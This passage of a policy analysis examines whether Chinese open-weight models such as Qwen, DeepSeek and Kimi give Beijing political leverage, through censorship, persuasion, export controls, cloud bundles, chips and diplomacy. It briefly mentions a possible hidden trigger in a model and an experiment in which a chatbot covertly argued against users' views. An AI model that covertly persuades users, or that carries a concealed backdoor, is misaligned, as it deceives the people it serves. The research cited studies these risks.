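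But a test covers only the questions and languages it includes. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model aggressively defended Beijing's policy in Xinjiang when they asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when they asked in Thai and Hindi. A Thai ministry that tested the model only in Thai would have missed the bias in its English answers.

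Researchers can also learn about a model's political limits by examining its internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature, roughly a recurring pattern of activity, linked to Chinese government positions in DeepSeek-R1 and in Qwen3. The team designed a test of how that feature affects answers to 30 sensitive questions. Work like this suggests that McGuire's claim is somewhat too strong, though finding one such feature doesn't rule out others.

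A deliberately hidden trigger would be harder to find. Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, said in an article republished by KrASIA that building one was "theoretically possible", but knew of no documented case.

### Andrew Ng's soft-power argument

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compares AI models to Hollywood films. In remarks Gardels reports in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Ng says that if someone asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the answer will reflect the values of the country that made the model. He therefore considers the spread of a country's models "a tremendous source of soft power influence".

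The example fits some Chinese models better than others. R1 often refuses to discuss Tiananmen, but Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, would discuss the massacre in several languages. The Qwen3 model they tested refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, so Ng's argument may apply better to newer releases.

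Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, told Gardels that models everywhere carry their society's limits, such as Western sensitivity about race and gender. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago argues in ChinaFile that such comparisons are a false equivalence, because the Chinese state imposes its limits and allows no appeal. Wang's distinction matters for judging censorship, but Lee's point doesn't really count against Ng, because if every model carries somebody's values, it matters more whose models people use.

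A better reply is that many users never raise these subjects. Carl Franzen of the technology site VentureBeat told ChinaFile that businesses are more likely to need answers to "Where is my order?" than to questions about Taiwan. Even R1's limits seem to apply mainly to direct questions. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise and translate articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and saw no sign of censorship.

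Most people who use chatbots for news, history or homework will never fine-tune a model. They may not even know that a product runs on a Chinese model, since the licences often don't require the product's maker to tell them.

### Does a slanted answer change anyone's mind?

The most relevant experiment is in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

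The experiment did not test Chinese models or opinions about China. Its participants already had a view on the policy, and someone who has never thought about Xinjiang might be easier to influence. It also lasted only eight weeks, which is too short to show whether a small effect would grow over years. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people absorb whatever slant their chatbot has. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models instructed to argue for a side persuaded people, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect.

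*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found across 18,978 conversations that AI openly trying to persuade people was more effective than professional canvassers and champion debaters. R1's stock paragraph about Taiwan is very different from this kind of persuasion. A Chinese developer could train a model to argue Beijing's case actively, but users would then notice the slant more easily. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that the persuasive power seen in studies has carried over to the real world.

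Refusals and omissions work differently, by leaving people uninformed. A student who gets no useful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown may keep the same opinion of China but never learn what happened. Persuasion experiments do not measure that lack of knowledge. Outside China, the student can look elsewhere if they realise something is missing.

### Goodwill without agreement

Some of the soft power that people attribute to open models is unrelated to how the models answer political questions. Kevin Xu, a technology investor quoted by ChinaFile, argues that sharing technology freely is a "brilliant way" to win attention and build a lasting brand. Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University told ChinaFile that China presents itself as a benevolent partner, while American rhetoric is about dominance.

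The evidence for such goodwill is mostly anecdotal. ChinaFile describes a Reddit meme with thousands of likes that shows Chinese AI labs as a small hero facing a giant called "closed source big tech". Another Reddit user wrote that they cared about getting an equal or better product for less money, not about Tiananmen or Taiwan. The meme suggests some warmth towards Chinese companies, the comment suggests little more than a liking for low prices, and neither suggests agreement with Beijing.

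Survey evidence is thin too. Colville and colleagues cite a poll of 292 European AI users from the first half of 2025, in which 87% were willing to use Chinese models. The poll measured willingness to use a product, and people can buy a Chinese phone without thinking better of China. A real test would ask the same people, before and after several months of using a Chinese model, how they feel about China and, separately, what they believe about Taiwan and Xinjiang.

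## Can China gain leverage from what surrounds the model?

A ministry may have a copy of Qwen that nobody can take away, and may have retrained it to answer freely about Taiwan, but in a year or two the ministry will want a better model. Sharma argues that countries adopting Chinese models come to depend on future releases. Sharma also points to the cloud services, chips and training programmes that Chinese companies offer around the models. These arguments are harder for the sceptics to answer than the one about censorship, because they can hold even if everything the sceptics say about a downloaded file is true.

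### The next release

Beijing has at least considered keeping its best models at home. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks led by the commerce ministry that began in June 2026. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and Webster inferred in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. By 1 October, Fedasiuk thought China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

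A draft followed on 16 October, in which China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three are in AI and involve large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one.

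According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, the draft restricts the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Both are exempt because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it isn't exempt because it is a closed model.

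*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's explanation of how the rules would work. The table combines this explanation with the magazine's account of the prohibited category.

| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or papers that are already public | Exempt |
| New open release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
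| Foreign customers use a model through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| A lightweight version runs on a customer's own device | Not covered |
| A company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| A company installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| A model trained on what China classes as "core data" | Prohibited |

Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final list by early December. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the stated aims include preventing the misuse of, for example, systems that write malicious software on their own.

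As drafted, the rules would barely affect downloads, but a government that issues licences automatically can later stop doing so. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the supply, although it isn't doing so now. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Thorbecke's reading fits the draft better because the licences would be automatic, but the two readings are compatible.

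Beijing would have trouble aiming a threat to withhold new models at a single country. If Alibaba publishes the next Qwen, anyone can copy it, including people in the country Beijing wants to punish, and withholding it would hurt every foreign user, including those in friendly countries. Hosted access is much easier to use against one country, since a company can close accounts there without an export law.

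A threat also gives users a reason to prepare. The self-hosting ministry in the earlier example would lose at most $200,000 over two years if Alibaba cut it off from new versions. Suppose that for $30,000 it could keep a second model tested and ready, which would reduce the loss to $50,000. If p is the chance of a cut-off in those two years, the fallback is worth its price when

p × ($200,000 − $50,000) > $30,000, or p > 20%

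A ministry that puts the chance at 5% won't pay for the fallback. If Beijing's threats raise its estimate to 40%, it will, and then it has no reason to make a concession worth more than $50,000. A sudden threat could still work once, because a fallback takes time to build, and some ministries have neither the money nor the engineers for one.

In June, for example, the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking capabilities. It has since lifted them, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. IAPP's *A view from DC China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that the order to cut off foreign users had unnerved executives, who warned that it could undermine Washington's programme for selling American AI abroad. This is evidence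 of unease, but it doesn't show that customers left. Still, Chinese suppliers would have the same problem, and Gradient Flow was already advising users in the summer to stop assuming that they would get every future Chinese release.

This route to leverage depends on downloads more than any other. A country that has built a lot on Qwen loses more when new versions stop coming than one that has built nothing. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. The further Chinese open models are ahead of the alternatives, the more serious that dependency becomes. As long as Amazon, Mistral and others keep publishing strong models, Beijing can cause inconvenience and expense by withholding Chinese ones, but probably not enough to make a government change its policy.

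### Paid services and bundles

Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. According to Sharma, the cloud business's AI revenue now helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. Werdmuller (2026), in a personal blog post titled *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, argues that models are easy to swap, so a supplier's lasting advantage comes from contracts, connections to a company's other systems and convenient features. A business that rents Alibaba's servers, stores its records there and connects its payroll to them will find it hard to leave, whichever model it uses.

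Downloading Qwen may lead a user to Alibaba Cloud, but people can also run the model on American clouds or their own machines without becoming Alibaba Cloud customers. It would help to know how many Qwen users go on to buy cloud services from Alibaba, and how many of those buyers are governments.

Kimi K3 is unusual because its licence sets terms for large hosting businesses, which gives Moonshot some power over companies that already have the weights. Moonshot's revenue from its own API has reportedly tripled since the release. In principle, Moonshot could offer one country's cloud companies better terms than another's, perhaps under pressure from Beijing. Sharma gives no example of this, and notes that Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. A ministry running K3 for itself is not a large hosting business, so the clause could affect it only by reducing its choice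 of hosts.

Huawei offers much more than a model. It opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, pitches "sovereign AI agents" directly to governments in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Emily Weinstein of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, fears a "Huawei model on steroids". China can offer infrastructure along with the AI model at little or no cost, and countries could end up relying on systems that don't work with American ones.

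This is a realistic way to gain leverage, and it hardly depends on downloads. A government whose records and applications sit in a Huawei data centre would depend on Huawei even if it ran Llama there. The sovereign AI index described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* also covers computing and data, and language models make up only about 36% of its projects. But Chinese companies have American competitors in this market. Sharma acknowledges that African sovereign-AI projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants, and that American firms also run training programmes.

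In 2025 Malaysia's government launched what it called sovereign AI, a complete bundle of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips. It retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The episode shows that Chinese suppliers can put such a bundle together and that a government may find it attractive. However, only the United States demonstrably used leverage over Malaysia. It could make Malaysia withdraw an announcement about hardware, but nobody could have stopped a Malaysian engineer from downloading the same DeepSeek weights.

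### Chips and technical standards

Nvidia's position in AI rests partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Developers have written code for CUDA for years, which makes it difficult for them to move to another company's hardware. Chinese chipmakers want the same advantage, and popular Chinese models could help them get it.

In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used an unfamiliar format for encoding the numbers a chip multiplies. The company said it had designed the format for the next generation of Chinese chips. Chips built to handle a format directly can run models that use it faster or with less memory, so a widely used model gives chipmakers a format to build for. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026. Sharma thinks the coordination was deliberate. Jamestown Foundation's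 *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* quotes a Chinese commentator, Liang, who goes further, saying that domestic products are "rapidly dismantling" the protection that CUDA gives Nvidia.

Sharma's evidence points to a slower process, since moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. As long as that is true, a foreign user of DeepSeek has no technical need to buy Chinese hardware. First-day support mainly gives users Chinese chips as a second option, which weakens Nvidia's hold over them (and Washington's, through its chip export rules) but doesn't give China a similar hold. China would gain leverage only if foreign governments bought its chips in quantity and then found their software tied to them. Supply is also a constraint because, as McGuire pointed out, American firms make almost all the chips suitable for a model as large as K3. Downloads could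 help Chinese chipmakers by creating demand for hardware that runs DeepSeek well, but so far the evidence shows sellers preparing, with little sign of foreign buyers.

Some argue that technical standards are a separate source of power. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission where Weinstein works, Luong (2026) warns that American companies could lose the ability to set AI standards and norms. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text, and step-by-step reasoning before an answer. Both techniques are now common in leading models.

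This is real technical influence, but it gives DeepSeek little to withhold, because other labs can use a published technique without needing anything more from DeepSeek. Huawei's position in mobile networks is stronger. It holds many of the patents that companies have declared essential to the 5G standard, so other manufacturers may need its permission to build compatible equipment. A data format could give a Chinese company similar power if the company controlled it and most chips and software came to require it. DeepSeek's format is nowhere near that yet.

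### Gains to Chinese industry

*Two Loops* is mainly about how open models strengthen China itself. In what Luong calls the digital loop, free models attract users, whose work on the models improves them and attracts more users. In the physical loop, cheap models make it easier to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots, which produce specialised data that developers can use to improve the next models. Beijing encourages this by treating data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and letting companies list it as an asset on their balance sheets.

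American chip controls mostly slow the first loop. Luong argues that they do much less to slow the second, because companies can now deploy useful models with less computing power and the factories are already in China. American developers might struggle to obtain similar data even if their models stayed ahead on benchmarks.

If Luong is right, China could end up with better robots and cheaper manufacturing, which matters a great deal in a contest between great powers. But that is different from power over people who download Qwen. The data in the second loop comes from Chinese factories, which could use Qwen just as well if nobody abroad used it. A German manufacturer that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba no data.

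Foreign users contribute more to the first loop, but mainly when they publish what they have made. Luong counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, and both Alibaba and its American competitors can study any of them. Downloads therefore accompany the industrial gains more than they cause them. Those gains might one day give China leverage if, for example, other countries came to depend on Chinese robots, but that leverage would come from robot sales rather than model downloads.

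### Diplomacy

In the July speech, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries help with building AI, Chinese open-source models, training for thousands of practitioners and new institutions to shape global rules, according to *China wants the world to use its AI*, a column in The Straits Times (Tan, 2026). One such institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

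The October draft connects this diplomacy to export policy. China's commerce ministry said it would give "more convenience and support" to technology exports that the organisation's members need for training and capacity-building, sharing technology and writing rules together. This is a promise to the members, and the ministry mentioned no duty on them to adopt Chinese models or back Chinese positions. Such a duty would be much stronger evidence of leverage.

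Preferential treatment could still become useful to Beijing. If China restricted exports of its best unpublished models and made exceptions for members, it could reward governments individually, which it cannot do with a public download. Countries might then join, or stay quiet in a dispute, to gain or keep access. This leverage would come from models that the public cannot download. Popular free models probably help less directly, by making China's offer to share technology more believable. A diplomat who promises AI assistance to Kenya can point out that China has already shared good models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

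### Is this Huawei again?

American politicians often compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Seven senators cited the programme to remove that equipment when they asked the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models. Sharma thinks the comparison holds for the infrastructure around a model but not for the weight file itself, and uses Ethiopia to show how dependence on telecoms equipment arose.

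In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled Chinese rival of Huawei, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. No Western lender would match the offer, which didn't require Ethiopia to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition and faced more than a decade of repayments, and by the next contract it had lost much of its bargaining power. It regained some by splitting the work between ZTE and Huawei.

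Several features made that network difficult to leave, and a downloaded model shares only some of them.

| Source of difficulty in telecoms | Downloaded weights | Weights sold with Chinese cloud or hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Crews must replace equipment at many sites | No | Yes, for data centres and chips |
| The buyer owes money to a Chinese lender | No, the weights are free | Yes, if Chinese credit pays for the project |
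| Replacement can interrupt the service | Little, since the old model can keep running | Yes, if the supplier runs the whole system |
| New parts must work with the supplier's old ones | Partly, because fine-tuned versions do not transfer | Often |
| The buyer wants the supplier's next generation | Yes | Yes |
| Staff know one supplier's system | Partly, since most skills transfer | Yes, especially after supplier-run training |

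The American removal programme pays for replacing equipment, and Ethiopia had to repay Chinese credit, but neither cost applies to a file. The last three features in the table apply to weights to some degree, so the next release is a more serious concern than the one already downloaded. Only the bundle has every feature, but a government can avoid some of them by paying in cash or by renting cloud capacity on short contracts.

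Subsidy is another similarity between Huawei and Chinese AI. A Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the prices that Chinese state credit made possible for Huawei's customers. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. Cheap electricity helps Chinese companies undercut rivals on hosted services, but it doesn't help someone running Qwen in Nairobi, who pays the local price for power.

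Even the telecoms precedent gives limited support to the claim that dependence becomes political power. Sharma notes that no one has publicly confirmed a case of China using a Huawei backdoor for espionage, and argues that the power comes from the dependency itself. In that account, Ethiopia lost bargaining power over price and contract terms, and a second Chinese company was enough to restore some of it. Sharma does not identify a political concession that Beijing won by threatening to withdraw support for the network.
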